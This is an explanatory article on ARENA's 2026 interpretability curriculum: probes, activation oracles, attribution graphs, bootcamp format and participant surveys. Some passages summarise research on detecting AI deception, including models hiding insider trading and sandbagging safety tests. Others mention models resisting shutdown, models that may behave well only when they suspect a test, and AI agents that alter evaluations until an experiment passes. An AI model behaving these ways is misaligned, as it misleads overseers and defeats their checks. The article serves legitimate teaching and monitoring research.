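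Prompting is often enough to change what a model writes. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and several methods that edit activations, and prompting steered models best. A learner who gets a steering vector to work should compare it with a sentence of instructions before calling it useful. The vector may still be interesting as evidence about how the model represents a task.

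### Linear probes

Linear probes read activations but, unlike steering, don't change them. The full exercise set on probes came out in February 2026, though ARENA had already listed linear probes and inference-time intervention among the topics of that January's bootcamp.

The first part replicates *The Geometry of Truth*, by Sam Marks and Max Tegmark. An independent companion page, *ARENA chapter 1.3.1 · Linear Probes*, describes the argument as a series of increasingly demanding tests:

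1. Run the model on true and false statements, for example that the Spanish word "gato" means "cat" and that "aire" means "silver". Save the activation at the final period, by which point the model has read the whole claim.
2. Plot the activations in two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most, and see whether true and false statements separate.
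3. Train a probe at each layer to find where the separation is clearest. Then test it on statements about another topic.
4. Add or subtract the probe's direction while the model judges a statement, and check whether its probability of answering "TRUE" rises or falls.

The learner compares two probes. One is simply the difference between the average activations for true and false statements:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

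The other is logistic regression, which finds the direction that best classifies the training examples. It often classifies slightly better than the difference of means, but the difference of means can work better for editing activations.

A made-up example with two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. Truth contributes (1, 1) to the activation when a statement is true and (−1, −1) when it is false. An unrelated property adds −3, 0 or 3 to the second number, equally often. The difference of means is (2, 2), which is what changes when a false statement becomes true. As a classifier, it gets a third of the statements wrong because of the unrelated property. Logistic regression can classify them all correctly by using only the first number. But if the learner adds (2, 0) to a false statement's activation, the second number ends up 2 too low for a true statement, so the edit has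 also changed the unrelated property.

Marks and Tegmark found this pattern in real models. Their difference-of-means probes carried over to new datasets about as well as other probes, and the difference-of-means directions influenced the models' answers more.

The fourth test matters because a model may encode information that it doesn't use. Bau Lab's *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability*, part of a university course, illustrates this with a probe that detects a film review's negative sentiment in a middle layer. The probe's success doesn't show whether later layers use that information. A probe for truth can also detect how plausible a sentence sounds. Negated statements help separate the two, since "Paris is not in Japan" is true but unusual to write.

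Inference-time intervention uses probes to steer a model. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used probes to find attention heads that encode whether an answer is truthful, then shifted those heads' outputs in the truthful direction as the model generated text. This raised the score of Alpaca, a small instruction-following model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions.

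### Probes for deception and high-stakes requests

The second part of the set draws on Apollo Research's work on detecting lies. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested whether the probes could detect more realistic deception, such as a model hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test.

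The probe achieved an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random deceptive response a higher score than a random honest one. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

Even with numbers this good, a probe monitoring ordinary traffic could raise mostly false alarms, because very little of that traffic would be deceptive. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are correct. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probes promising for monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defense.

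Probing for deception also requires choosing which tokens to read. A false statement is complete at its last token, but a lie may occupy only part of a long response, so averaging over the whole response can dilute the signal. The companion page warns that a deception probe may respond to tone or moral content that tends to accompany lying in its training data.

For requests with high stakes, the set uses attention probes, which learn where to look:

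$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot x_1, \dots, q \cdot x_n)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $q$ sets how much each token counts, and $v$ reads out the property. Suppose one token in a 50-token request has a readout of 10 and the others have 0. A plain average gives 0.2, while an attention probe that puts 90% of its weight on that token gives 9.

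### Activation oracles

A probe can detect only the property it was trained to detect. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. It is usually a copy of the model under study with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the original ones.

To use one, a researcher:

1. runs the original model on a text and saves its activations at some tokens;
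2. writes a prompt for the oracle that contains one placeholder token for each saved activation, followed by a question such as "What is the model's goal?";
3. runs the oracle with a hook that adds the saved activations at the placeholders in an early layer;
4. reads the oracle's answer.

Activations from a later layer can be much longer vectors than those in the oracle's early layers, so the hook rescales them. If $v_i$ is a saved activation and $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder,

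$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

A saved vector of length 200 would shrink to length 40 if the oracle's own vector had length 40. Its direction stays the same.

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained oracles on several kinds of data, including questions about system prompts, classification tasks and predicting nearby text from an activation. The oracles could recover information fine-tuned into a model, even when it was not in the prompt and the oracles had never trained on a fine-tuned model's activations. The best oracles matched or beat other methods that use a model's internals on all four main tests, and matched or beat all other methods on three of them.

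ARENA's exercises mostly follow the demonstration notebook published with this research, but add two tasks. Learners write their own function to run an oracle from the base model and adapter, assembling the prompt and the hook themselves. They also try model diffing (looking for what fine-tuning changed) on models that misbehave because of fine-tuning.

An oracle is convenient, but its answers are harder to check than a probe's. The oracle is a language model, so it can produce a plausible guess even when the activation contains little relevant information. A simple control is to ask the same question with activations from an unrelated text. If the answer doesn't change, it probably came from the question. Even a correct answer doesn't show how the original model performed its computation.

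### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs are closer to the chapter's older material on circuits. ARENA used to teach autoencoders in one very long set, which the 2026 release divided by topic. Set 1.3.3, under "Probing and Representations", covers individual autoencoders and how to use them. Set 1.4.2, under "Circuits", covers how latents affect one another, first with gradients between latents, then with transcoders and full attribution graphs.

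The gradient of a later latent with respect to an earlier one shows how much a tiny change in the earlier latent would affect the later one. This gradient can be misleading when an MLP lies between them. If a ReLU neuron in the MLP has an input of −0.1, the gradient through it is zero, although a slightly larger input would switch the neuron on.

A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It looks like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input $x$ instead of rebuilding its own input:

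$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f + b_d, \qquad L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The MLP's work now goes through a few active latents. To build a graph for one prompt, the learner then:

1. runs the model and saves its attention patterns, the divisors of its layer normalizations and the active transcoder latents;
2. adds an error term to each transcoder's output, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the total matches the real MLP;
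3. holds the attention patterns, divisors and error terms fixed, which makes every route from one latent to the next linear;
4. runs a backward pass from each latent and each likely next token to find how much every earlier part contributed to it;
5. prunes the graph.

Suppose source latent $s$ has activation $f_s$ and decoder direction $d_s$, and target latent $t$ has encoder direction $e_t$. If $J$ is the fixed linear map between them, the edge is

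$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\; e_t^T J\, d_s$$

Because everything on the route is linear, this is an exact contribution to the target's input, not just the effect of a tiny change.

The unpruned graph is usually far too large to read. Pruning ranks each part by its influence on the output over all routes. The code converts the edges into each target to shares of their total size, ignoring signs, and adds up the routes of every length:

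$$N_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_r |A_{r \to t}|}, \qquad B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots$$

In a made-up graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", three latents feed the logit for "Austin". The Texas latent has an edge of 6, the capitals latent 3 and the punctuation latent 1, so their shares of its input are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The Texas latent gets 80% of its own input from a Dallas latent and 20% from the punctuation latent. Dallas therefore has an influence of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, although it has no direct edge to the logit, and punctuation has 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22. Texas, Dallas and capitals together have 86% of the total influence, so a rule that keeps the top latents until they reach 80% would drop punctuation.

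ARENA's learners first write the hooks, backward passes and pruning code themselves. They then use circuit-tracer, a library that also lets them group related latents and test the groups by changing their activations. These tests are necessary because the attribution graph describes a modified copy of the model.

When Anthropic's researchers did this with the Dallas prompt, replacing the activity of the Texas latents with that of the California latents, the model answered "Sacramento". Their results also show that the method is only partial. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) found that a model with its MLPs replaced, and no error terms, gave the same top prediction as the original about half the time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

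Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, which limits what they can show about the circuit in the IOI exercises. In that circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph would show the name movers copying "Mary" but not why they attend to that name, so learners need patching for that part of the circuit.

### Interpretability in the alignment science chapter

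Several interpretability methods now appear outside the interpretability chapter. McDougall took the idea for an alignment science chapter from Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and three of the chapter's five exercise sets draw directly on the blog. The sets start from a behavior, such as a model resisting shutdown, and use whatever methods help explain it, often including experiments that don't involve the model's internals.

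The exercise set on reasoning models combines tests of a model's outputs with tests of its internals. Learners study which sentences in a model's written reasoning determine its answer. They first delete a sentence, let the model continue from there many times, and see how often the answer changes. Then they examine the model's attention patterns and alter them to test the same sentences.

Another set is about the personality a chatbot presents. Learners replicate work on the "assistant axis", a direction in activation space that separates assistant-like characters from more fantastical ones. Ordinary steering would push every activation along this axis. Activation capping only changes those that have drifted too far:

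$$h' = h + \max(0,\ \tau - h \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the unit-length axis and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed along it. With $\tau = 2$, an activation at 0.5 moves up to 2 and one at 3 stays at 3. Since most activations don't change, capping can prevent drift without harming the model's abilities. Learners then extract vectors for more specific traits, and a second model scores how well the responses show the trait and whether they still make sense.

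ARENA's descriptions of the bootcamp have followed this shift. In autumn 2025, ARENA told applicants that the interpretability week would also cover "model internals", such as steering vectors. In its next call for applicants, ARENA replaced "model internals" with "alignment science" and gave reasoning models as the example. For the ninth run, it added model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault.

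### The failed steering experiment

The first alignment science set uses model organisms for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The set is based mainly on work by Anna Soligo and Edward Turner, who reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters, small enough for experiments like ARENA's.

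This set contains the failed steering experiment that learners have to explain. McDougall included exercises like this because AI agents are good at quickly writing a first version of an experiment, but may respond to a bad result by changing the evaluation until the experiment passes.

Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has length 100 and a steering vector of length 5 has no visible effect. The learner multiplies the vector by 40, and a second model now scores the answers as highly misaligned. If the scaled vector is perpendicular to the residual stream, their sum has length about 224. Layer normalization then reduces the original activation to about 45% of its previous strength, so the steered model may be producing nonsense that the second model wrongly scores as misaligned.

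The learner could test this by reading the answers, scoring coherence separately, and adding a random vector of the same length. If the random vector produces the same scores, the result doesn't depend on the direction. If only the real vector raises the scores and the text stays coherent, the learner can then ask whether it encodes misalignment or just the subject of the training data.

None of this needs much code, but it takes judgment that a passing test function can't measure. The learner still knows from the start that something is wrong, whereas in research noticing that is often the harder problem.

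### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team at Google DeepMind had given up on the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of current models and measures progress on tasks with a testable result. It has no reason to prefer a circuit if a probe or a well-chosen prompt works.

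At least one other course teaches a similar view. The syllabus for *Interpretability & Evals*, a course from the MIT student group MAIA, pairs Anthropic's attribution graphs with Nanda's argument that interpretability will never reliably catch deceptive AI and should be one defense among several.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for continuing. A model might behave well because it has good goals or because it suspects a test. We may not be able to tell which from its behavior alone, but we might if we knew the mechanism. Gao also disputes that progress has stalled, citing work in which he and his colleagues trained models with most weights set to zero. On simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

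This is a good reason for some people to keep trying. It is a weaker reason to center a beginner's week on circuits, because researchers still can't fully explain how GPT-2 Small does a much-studied task, and nobody has shown that small circuits in specially trained models will help with the largest models. Probes have more immediate uses, but they require someone to know what to look for and have suitable examples. Gao's argument is strongest when people have neither the knowledge nor the examples.

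ARENA's 2026 release combines the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Linear probes and activation oracles suit the pragmatic approach, while building an attribution graph from scratch is closer to the ambitious one. The rebalancing began well before Nanda's announcement, since O'Rourke and McDougall had called for a broader course in 2023.

According to ARENA's report on the eighth run, one of the 26 participants asked whether mechanistic interpretability should get less emphasis because industry priorities were shifting. ARENA said it took the feedback on the interpretability week seriously and was considering how to improve the week. The concern was not widespread, since more participants chose that week as their favorite than any other, but their enjoyment may not be a good guide to how much interpretability they need.

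ARENA again planned a full week of interpretability for its ninth run. The new topic list includes linear probes and pragmatic interpretability but no longer includes superposition. The same page still lists superposition and grokking among the exercises participants can choose after finishing the core material.

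## How the bootcamp teaches the interpretability week

The interpretability week is the second of the bootcamp's five weeks. It follows an optional week on neural network fundamentals and comes before reinforcement learning, evaluations and a final project. In the eighth run it lasted from June 1 to June 5, 2026.

### Who gets in

ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth run, compared with about 370 for the seventh and 280 for the sixth. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and then have an online interview. For the eighth run, the coding test was open from March 19 to April 5, and the interviews took place over the next five days. ARENA sent its decisions on April 15, about six weeks before the start. It had rushed this process for the fourth run and concluded that it had probably lost strong candidates who couldn't arrange five weeks off work with so little notice.

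ARENA selects applicants for technical ability, especially in Python, and for how likely they are to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. ARENA described the seventh run's coding test as similar to the puzzles on LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews. It keeps some other details of selection private to avoid problems in future rounds.

ARENA's report on the eighth run gives two figures for how many people it accepted. One is 30 offers, and the other is 35 people selected, of whom 8 couldn't come. The second fits better with the 27 people who started, one of whom left partway through. By that count, about 6% of applicants got an offer.

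Of the 26 who finished, 12 had or were working toward a doctorate, 8 had already worked or done research in AI safety, and 4 had spent more than a year as professional software engineers. Their fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. ARENA's sixth run included an 18-year-old student and a 53-year-old professional. Before arriving, participants spend about eight hours preparing in linear algebra, PyTorch and einops, a library for rearranging tensors.

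ARENA doesn't consider itself an entry-level program. Its results come from people who passed a demanding selection, so those results are weak evidence about how the same exercises would work for an average programmer. Demand has continued, and by late November 2026 ARENA had published a call for applicants to a tenth run, which Zhang links to in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program* (2026).

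### A working day

The day runs from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., according to a former participant who later worked as a TA, with lunch at noon and a break at 3:30, leaving about five and a half to six and a half hours of work. It starts with a lecture. Participants then work through a notebook in pairs, usually with a few short readings.

In pair programming, two people work together on the same code. During a path patching exercise, one partner might write the hook while the other checks that the remaining heads stay frozen. Explaining a step to a partner can also expose a misunderstanding that the test function would miss.

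The first two days cover the core material, and participants choose what to do on the last three. The former participant remembers five or six large notebooks to choose from. One suggestion was to try two of them on Wednesday and Thursday, then spend Friday on whichever was more interesting.

Pairs who get stuck can call a TA through a "summon TA" function in Slack. One participant in the sixth run said that the TAs sometimes only listened while people talked through their problem, and that this cleared up their thinking.

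TAs don't necessarily know every notebook well. Before helping to teach the interpretability week, the former participant had done only two of the five later notebooks and skimmed the beginnings of the others. That was enough to explain the main ideas and help people who were stuck. This preparation is probably less useful when a pair's code passes its tests but produces a strange plot, because a TA who hasn't done the exercise may not know whether the plot is expected or caused by a bug.

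Guest speakers give talks in the evenings. In the eighth run's interpretability week, they were McDougall, his Google DeepMind colleague Arthur Conmy, and Jordan Taylor of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants could question Conmy about the IOI circuit, which he helped trace. Nanda spoke in the fifth, sixth and seventh runs. Several participants in the eighth run considered the evening talks among the most valuable parts of the program because they learned how different organizations do safety research and hire.

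### Choosing partners

At the end of each day, participants scan a QR code and fill in a feedback form that takes about two minutes. ARENA feeds their answers about pair programming into an algorithm meant to match people with the partners they work with best. The form also has space for concerns and requests.

ARENA's reports don't explain the algorithm's rules, but a small example shows why matching the highest-rated pairs first isn't enough. Suppose Ana and Ben rate working together 9 out of 10. Pairing them leaves Cara and Dev, who rate working together only 4, for a total of 13. Pairing Ana with Cara (7) and Ben with Dev (8) gives a total of 15, and neither pair has a low rating.

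An algorithm like this also starts with little information. If partners change every day, someone in a cohort of 26 has worked with at most 5 of the other 25 people when the interpretability week starts, so the algorithm has to keep trying new pairs as well as repeating good ones. A pair that enjoys working together may not be the pair that learns most, since two friends with the same gaps in their knowledge could remain confused about the same things.

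### Disagreements about the format

Participants in the eighth run disagreed more about pair programming than about anything else in the program. Most liked it, and many thought it was the best format for this material. They also credited it with passing on skills the curriculum doesn't teach. In the fifth run, one participant told ARENA that partners could always fill gaps in their knowledge of PyTorch and einops, and another said working in pairs pushed them to think harder.

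The report on the eighth run doesn't give the critics' reasons. One likely problem is that both partners have to work at the same speed. The faster partner may get impatient, or the slower one may let the other write the code, which can pass the test function even if only one of them understands it, and then have trouble continuing alone.

Around ten of the 26 participants criticized the morning lectures, most often because they felt rushed, especially in the reinforcement learning week. A similar number praised the lectures, and one called them the most useful part of the day. A few people found the slides too crowded to read on the office's TV screen. Participants suggested several changes:

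- making the lectures longer and the pair programming shorter;
- having people read the material first and discuss it in a later session;
- handing out a short outline or concept map the evening before.

The outline would be the easiest to try, since it takes no time away from the exercises. The other two involve a tradeoff, and it isn't clear that any schedule would suit everyone. Participants' average rating of the teaching fell from 9.3 out of 10 in the fifth run to 8.7 in the sixth, with mostly the same staff. ARENA attributed the drop largely to personal preference, since some people wanted lectures at a different stage and others wanted none.

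### Why many participants don't finish

Several participants in the eighth run found the interpretability week more intense than the rest of the program. Some said that they and others had finished only about half of the intended material.

Some of this is deliberate. According to the former participant, the notebooks often contain more than anyone could do in a day, and even the shorter ones tend to fit only if people skip exercises or look at solutions, which ARENA recommends. The chapter also has too many exercise sets for the week, with seven main ones for the three days left after the two core sets.

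Missing an optional exercise set does little harm, because most don't depend on one another. Falling behind in the first two days is worse. Someone who hasn't understood hooks and ablation by Tuesday evening will probably struggle with path patching on Wednesday, and the next morning's lecture covers new material whether or not they have caught up.

Eight of the 27 participants in ARENA's sixth run thought the program was too short, and a main reason was that they wanted two weeks of interpretability. ARENA decided to keep the program at five weeks. In the eighth run, six of 26 thought it was too short. They mostly wanted time to review, organize what they had learned and catch up if they fell behind, rather than more content.

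In its report on the eighth run, ARENA proposed letting participants book individual sessions with TAs and holding group drop-in sessions on the afternoons of the hardest days. It gave the start of the interpretability week as an example of when midday help might be useful. This should help people who are stuck on one idea, but it doesn't reduce the amount of material, and drop-in sessions take time away from the exercises. For people who mainly need to consolidate what they've learned, a free half-day or a clearer list of exercises to skip might help more.

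### What participants reported

ARENA surveys participants before the first day and again on the last day. Since the fifth run, it has asked them to rate their skills both times on a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). In the fourth run, ARENA used a scale out of 7 and asked about three interpretability tasks only at the end, so that run has no before-and-after figures.

| Run | Participants | Interpretability skill, before → after | Confidence in finding circuits, before → after | Chose interpretability as favorite |
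|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0 | 33 | not reported | not reported; 5.64 out of 7 on three tasks, after only | not reported |
| ARENA 5.0 | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 4.0 → 8.0 | 8 |
| ARENA 6.0 | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 7.9 | 8 |
| ARENA 7.0 | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 15 |
| ARENA 8.0 | 26 | 3.7 → 6.3 | 4.3 → 7.9 | 9 |

Two of these figures differ within ARENA's reports. The eighth run's summary gives 6.4 instead of 6.3. One part of the sixth run's report gives a starting score of 3.4 instead of 3.7. That part has the same three starting scores as the fifth run's report, so they may be left over from it.

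In the eighth run, participants also rated their confidence in building a one-layer transformer from scratch. The average rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 gave themselves a 10. These ratings are plausible because everyone is supposed to do the transformer set and the result is easy to check.

Interpretability was not always the favorite. It tied with the final projects in the fifth run, and in the sixth it came second, with 8 votes to reinforcement learning's 9.

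In every run with before-and-after figures, participants' confidence in finding circuits rose more than their rating for interpretability as a whole. This may be because they had just practiced finding circuits, while learning about the field showed them how much of it they hadn't covered. Another possible reason is that the exercises make finding circuits look easier than it is, because most of the choices are already made in the notebook. Participants who spent the last three days on other topics may also have rated their ability to find circuits without tracing the IOI circuit.

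In its reports on the fifth, sixth and seventh runs, ARENA wrote that the week had turned beginners into "competent practitioners" who could contribute to interpretability research. The surveys can't support this claim, because they measure how participants rated their own ability. ARENA left it out of its report on the eighth run.

### Comparing one cohort with another

The average final rating for interpretability fell from 7.0 in the seventh run to 6.3 in the eighth, which was the first to use the new exercise sets. It would be easy to blame the new material, but the cohorts are too small for that. ARENA doesn't report how much individual ratings varied. If we assume a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

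$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{29} + \frac{2^2}{26}} \approx 0.54$$

A 95% confidence interval for the drop of 0.7 would then run from about −0.4 to 1.8, so chance alone could easily explain the drop. Chance is much less likely to explain the rises within each cohort, which are several times as large and appear in all four runs.

The two runs also differed in ways unrelated to the exercises. The eighth run took place during summer heatwaves, and participants slept in rooms without air conditioning, 40 minutes from the office. Four of them said the office was crowded enough to affect their concentration. Average enjoyment of the whole program fell from 9.7 to 8.8, so participants may have been more tired and less generous in their ratings.

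People in different cohorts may also use the scale differently. The eighth run had by far the most applicants per place, but its participants gave themselves lower starting scores for neural networks and PyTorch than those in the seventh. ARENA suggests that the many doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know, and doesn't think the cohort was weaker.

### Whether participants misjudged themselves

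People can also change how they use the scale during the program. Some participants in the sixth run said they realized as they learned more that their starting scores had been too high, so the survey understated their progress.

In the final survey of the seventh run, ARENA therefore began asking participants how accurately they had judged their own knowledge five weeks earlier. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated it, underestimated it or got it about right. In the eighth run, most thought they had been broadly accurate, a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, and two said they had overestimated.

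Participants who overestimate their starting level appear to gain less than they did, and those who underestimate it appear to gain more. For example, if someone starts at 5, ends at 7, and later decides that the 5 should have been a 3, the survey shows a gain of 2 points when the real gain was 4. Underestimating was more common in the eighth run, so that run's reported gains may be slightly too large, which is the opposite of the problem participants raised in the sixth.

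The correction is rough, because ARENA reports the direction of participants' mistakes but not their size, and the question covered their knowledge in general rather than interpretability. ARENA could improve it by asking participants at the end to rate their starting level again, separately for each skill. These ratings would also be biased, since people who have just worked hard for five weeks want to believe they improved.

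### What the surveys leave out

ARENA has no comparison group, and many of the able, motivated people it selects would have learned some interpretability over the program's five weeks anyway. ARENA instead asks participants to guess how long the interpretability week's material would have taken them to learn alone, and in the eighth run the average guess was 2.4 weeks. The week's effect is also harder to isolate because participants give their final ratings three weeks after it ends, by which time some have forgotten part of the material and others may have practiced it in their final projects.

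The people who run the bootcamp also assess it. Joly Scriven, who led operations, wrote the report on the eighth run, and Hindmarch, who led the program, reviewed it. ARENA depends on grants and has an interest in good results, and participants may rate generously the people who have taught, housed and fed them for a month. However, ARENA's reports include plenty of criticism, as well as scores that went down.

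A short skills test would fill the most important gap. On the first and last days, ARENA could give participants a small model they hadn't seen, ask which heads perform some simple task, and grade their evidence. This would show whether people who rate their confidence at 8 can choose an experiment and interpret its result without a notebook to guide them. One cohort might be too small to show much, but the four runs with before-and-after ratings had 110 participants in total. Applicants who narrowly missed a place could take the same test twice, five weeks apart, and serve as an imperfect comparison group.

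## Studying the notebooks without the bootcamp

Most people who apply to the bootcamp don't get a place, and ARENA publishes its material partly for them. They can use the same exercises, tests and solutions as the participants in London, but they have to set their own schedule and find their own help.

### Getting started

In February 2026 McDougall released a new website for the curriculum. It replaces pages built with Streamlit, a tool for making web apps in Python, and uses the same exercise files. Its course planner turns a learner's preferences into a weekly and daily schedule. In a sidebar, learners can select the material they are working on and ask a language model about it. They can also download the material and give it to another AI model, for example to start a project on the topic.

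The setup page lists Google Colab first, according to Kaieda. Colab runs notebooks on Google's computers through a browser, so learners can start without installing anything. The other options are to work in a code editor or rent a more powerful machine. Kaieda installed the material locally and found that two libraries for the autoencoder exercises were missing, although the requirements listed them. Local users can protect their answers by working in a copy of each notebook, because downloading an update can overwrite the original.

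On its self-study page, ARENA says it doesn't expect people to keep up with the in-person cohort. It runs a Slack group with channels for individual topics and for finding study partners.

ARENA recommends starting with Transformers from Scratch, followed by Intro to Mech Interp, and doesn't specify an order for the rest. Kaieda suggests doing chapter 0's optimization exercises before both. After those two sets, Kaieda moved on to the superposition set and concentrated on two of its parts.

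*How to work through the ARENA program on your own* suggests a low-commitment test for people unsure whether to study alone. They do enough of the prerequisites to move on, then the exercises on image-recognition networks, then Transformers from Scratch, and note how long each takes. The guide also advises against spending much time on the papers listed at the start of an exercise set unless something is unclear later. Its author already knew much of the theory, so people who know less may get more from the papers.

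### How long it takes

At the end of each recent run, ARENA asked participants how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone.

| Run | Interpretability week | All taught material |
|---|---|---|
| ARENA 6.0 | 3.5 weeks | 10.8 weeks |
| ARENA 7.0 | 3.2 weeks | 9.4 weeks |
| ARENA 8.0 | 2.4 weeks | 9.6 weeks |

These are guesses by participants who had studied with partners and TAs and had to imagine learning without them. They made the guesses three weeks after finishing the interpretability material, when they already knew which parts were hard and which they could have skipped, so they may have underestimated how long a newcomer would need to find this out. They may also have overestimated the time because they had enjoyed the program and wanted to give it credit.

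The length of a "week" is also ambiguous. If it means a bootcamp week, which has about 28 to 33 hours of work, then 2.4 weeks would be roughly 66 to 78 hours. Someone with ten free hours a week would need seven or eight weeks.

The interpretability estimate may have fallen to 2.4 weeks because participants in the eighth run had learned less. Participants estimated how long they would need to reach the same proficiency, and those in the eighth run rated their interpretability skills lower at the end than those in the seventh. Some had covered only about half of the material. AI assistants seem a less likely explanation, because they should have lowered the other estimates too. Between the seventh and eighth runs, the estimate for reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 weeks to 3.3, and the one for fundamentals rose from 1.6 to 2.6.

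Records of self-study are rare. *ARENA learning experience*, a log from when the curriculum still had a chapter on large training runs, gives a total of 42.7 hours for four chapters. The learner spent 3 hours on the transformer set and 5 on the introduction to interpretability, and found some of the second hard to understand. These times cover only selected exercises, because the learner skipped parts of both sets. Nanda once guessed that implementing a transformer would take 10 to 20 hours and learning the tools another 10 to 20, though he was extremely uncertain.

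Other learners describe slower progress:

- One person who commented on McDougall's announcement of the new material had started the exercises, stalled and taken a long break.
- An iOS developer who had attended a two-week course based on ARENA chose to spend the next month on the fundamentals, using flashcards and videos, because gaps in PyTorch and linear algebra had been the biggest obstacle.
- Another learner left the notebooks at the transformer stage and built GPT-2 in an empty repository. The biggest lesson came from a bug that replaced the residual stream with its normalized copy, so that each layer added its output to the wrong vector.

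A notebook's skeleton code or tests might have prevented the last learner's bug. That would have saved time, but the learner would have had less reason to think about why the original stream has to pass through unchanged.

People who give up rarely write about it, so these accounts can't show how many finish. According to the solo guide, people studying alone will probably get stuck more often and for longer, and some may not be able to concentrate for six or seven hours a day without a partner to share the work. A participant in ARENA's eighth run said the main benefit of attending was that "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than faster learning.

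### Courses that reuse the notebooks

Several groups have tried to supply that structure more cheaply or in less time. The best-documented attempt is the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time course for people who can't leave their jobs or families for a month. It ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, on 14 Saturdays from 9:30 to 5:00. After a one-hour lecture, participants worked through ARENA's notebooks in pairs, with one remote teaching assistant. They covered about one day of the bootcamp's material each week and spent the last three weeks on projects.

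Five of the Saturdays were about transformers and interpretability. Outside the sessions, participants studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week, so they may have spent about one and a half times as long on each day's material as people at the bootcamp. In general, they were moderately to very confident that they could explain the week's ideas to a newcomer. They had the most trouble with the exercises on the Othello-playing model, which the solo guide also describes as difficult to do without a partner.

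Of the 21 people who started, 19 finished, according to TARA's report. Finishing meant attending at least 10 sessions and completing a project. Each participant paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they finished. The organizers selected the 21 from 46 applicants without interviews or a coding test.

On average, the 19 finishers estimated that they would have had a 41.8% chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone, and nine put their chances at 30% or lower. These estimates can't be compared directly with TARA's 90% completion rate, because TARA covered only part of the curriculum and left out reinforcement learning entirely. They are also guesses from people who had just succeeded with support, and the two who dropped out didn't answer. Still, the estimates are low for people motivated enough to give up 14 Saturdays.

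The course cost 18,880 Australian dollars, or about 900 per participant, but this relied on volunteers and free venues. Seven people were satisfied with its length, seven found it a little too long and five found it a little too short. Some participants felt held back by partners at a different skill level. Fifteen of the 19 became more motivated to work in AI safety and one became less so, mainly because of the difficulty. One participant accepted a place in a research program, and three got part-time AI safety work because of their projects.

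ARBOx, run by the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), compresses the material into two full-time weeks, with lectures in the morning and pair programming with TAs in the afternoon. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) announced the first run for January 2025, and OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4 [deadline May 8th]* (2026) scheduled the fourth for June 28 to July 10, 2026. Participants pay nothing, and those from outside Oxford get free accommodation.

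The first week of the second ARBOx had one day each on image-recognition networks, transformers, induction heads and indirect object identification, plus another interpretability notebook. The second week had two days of reinforcement learning and three of project work. A former ARENA TA prefers this format because it provides much of ARENA's value in 40% of the time.

James Lester, OAISI's president, agrees that many participants get more than 40% of the value. But he thinks most people with five weeks available would learn more from all of ARENA than from ARBOx and three weeks of something else. Of 19 people surveyed after the second ARBOx, 14 were happy with the length, five wanted it longer and none wanted it shorter.

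Participants rated ARBOx 9.15 out of 10 on average for helping them develop technical skills. Lester warns that such ratings can mislead. He says much of the benefit seems to come from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which he thinks are hard to get from studying alone. If he is right, a short course may work well because people leave it ready to continue, even though they have seen only a few of the notebooks.

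ARENA tried a fully remote version in early 2024, on the platform of BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses. In its call for applicants, ARENA expected 20 to 40 people to take part full time. They would work in Colab, hand in exercises at the end of each day and get feedback on request. ARENA didn't expect remote participants to do as many exercises, so it promised to point out which ones were essential. It also set up Slack channels for questions and TA requests. Its reports on the last three runs cover only people who came to London.

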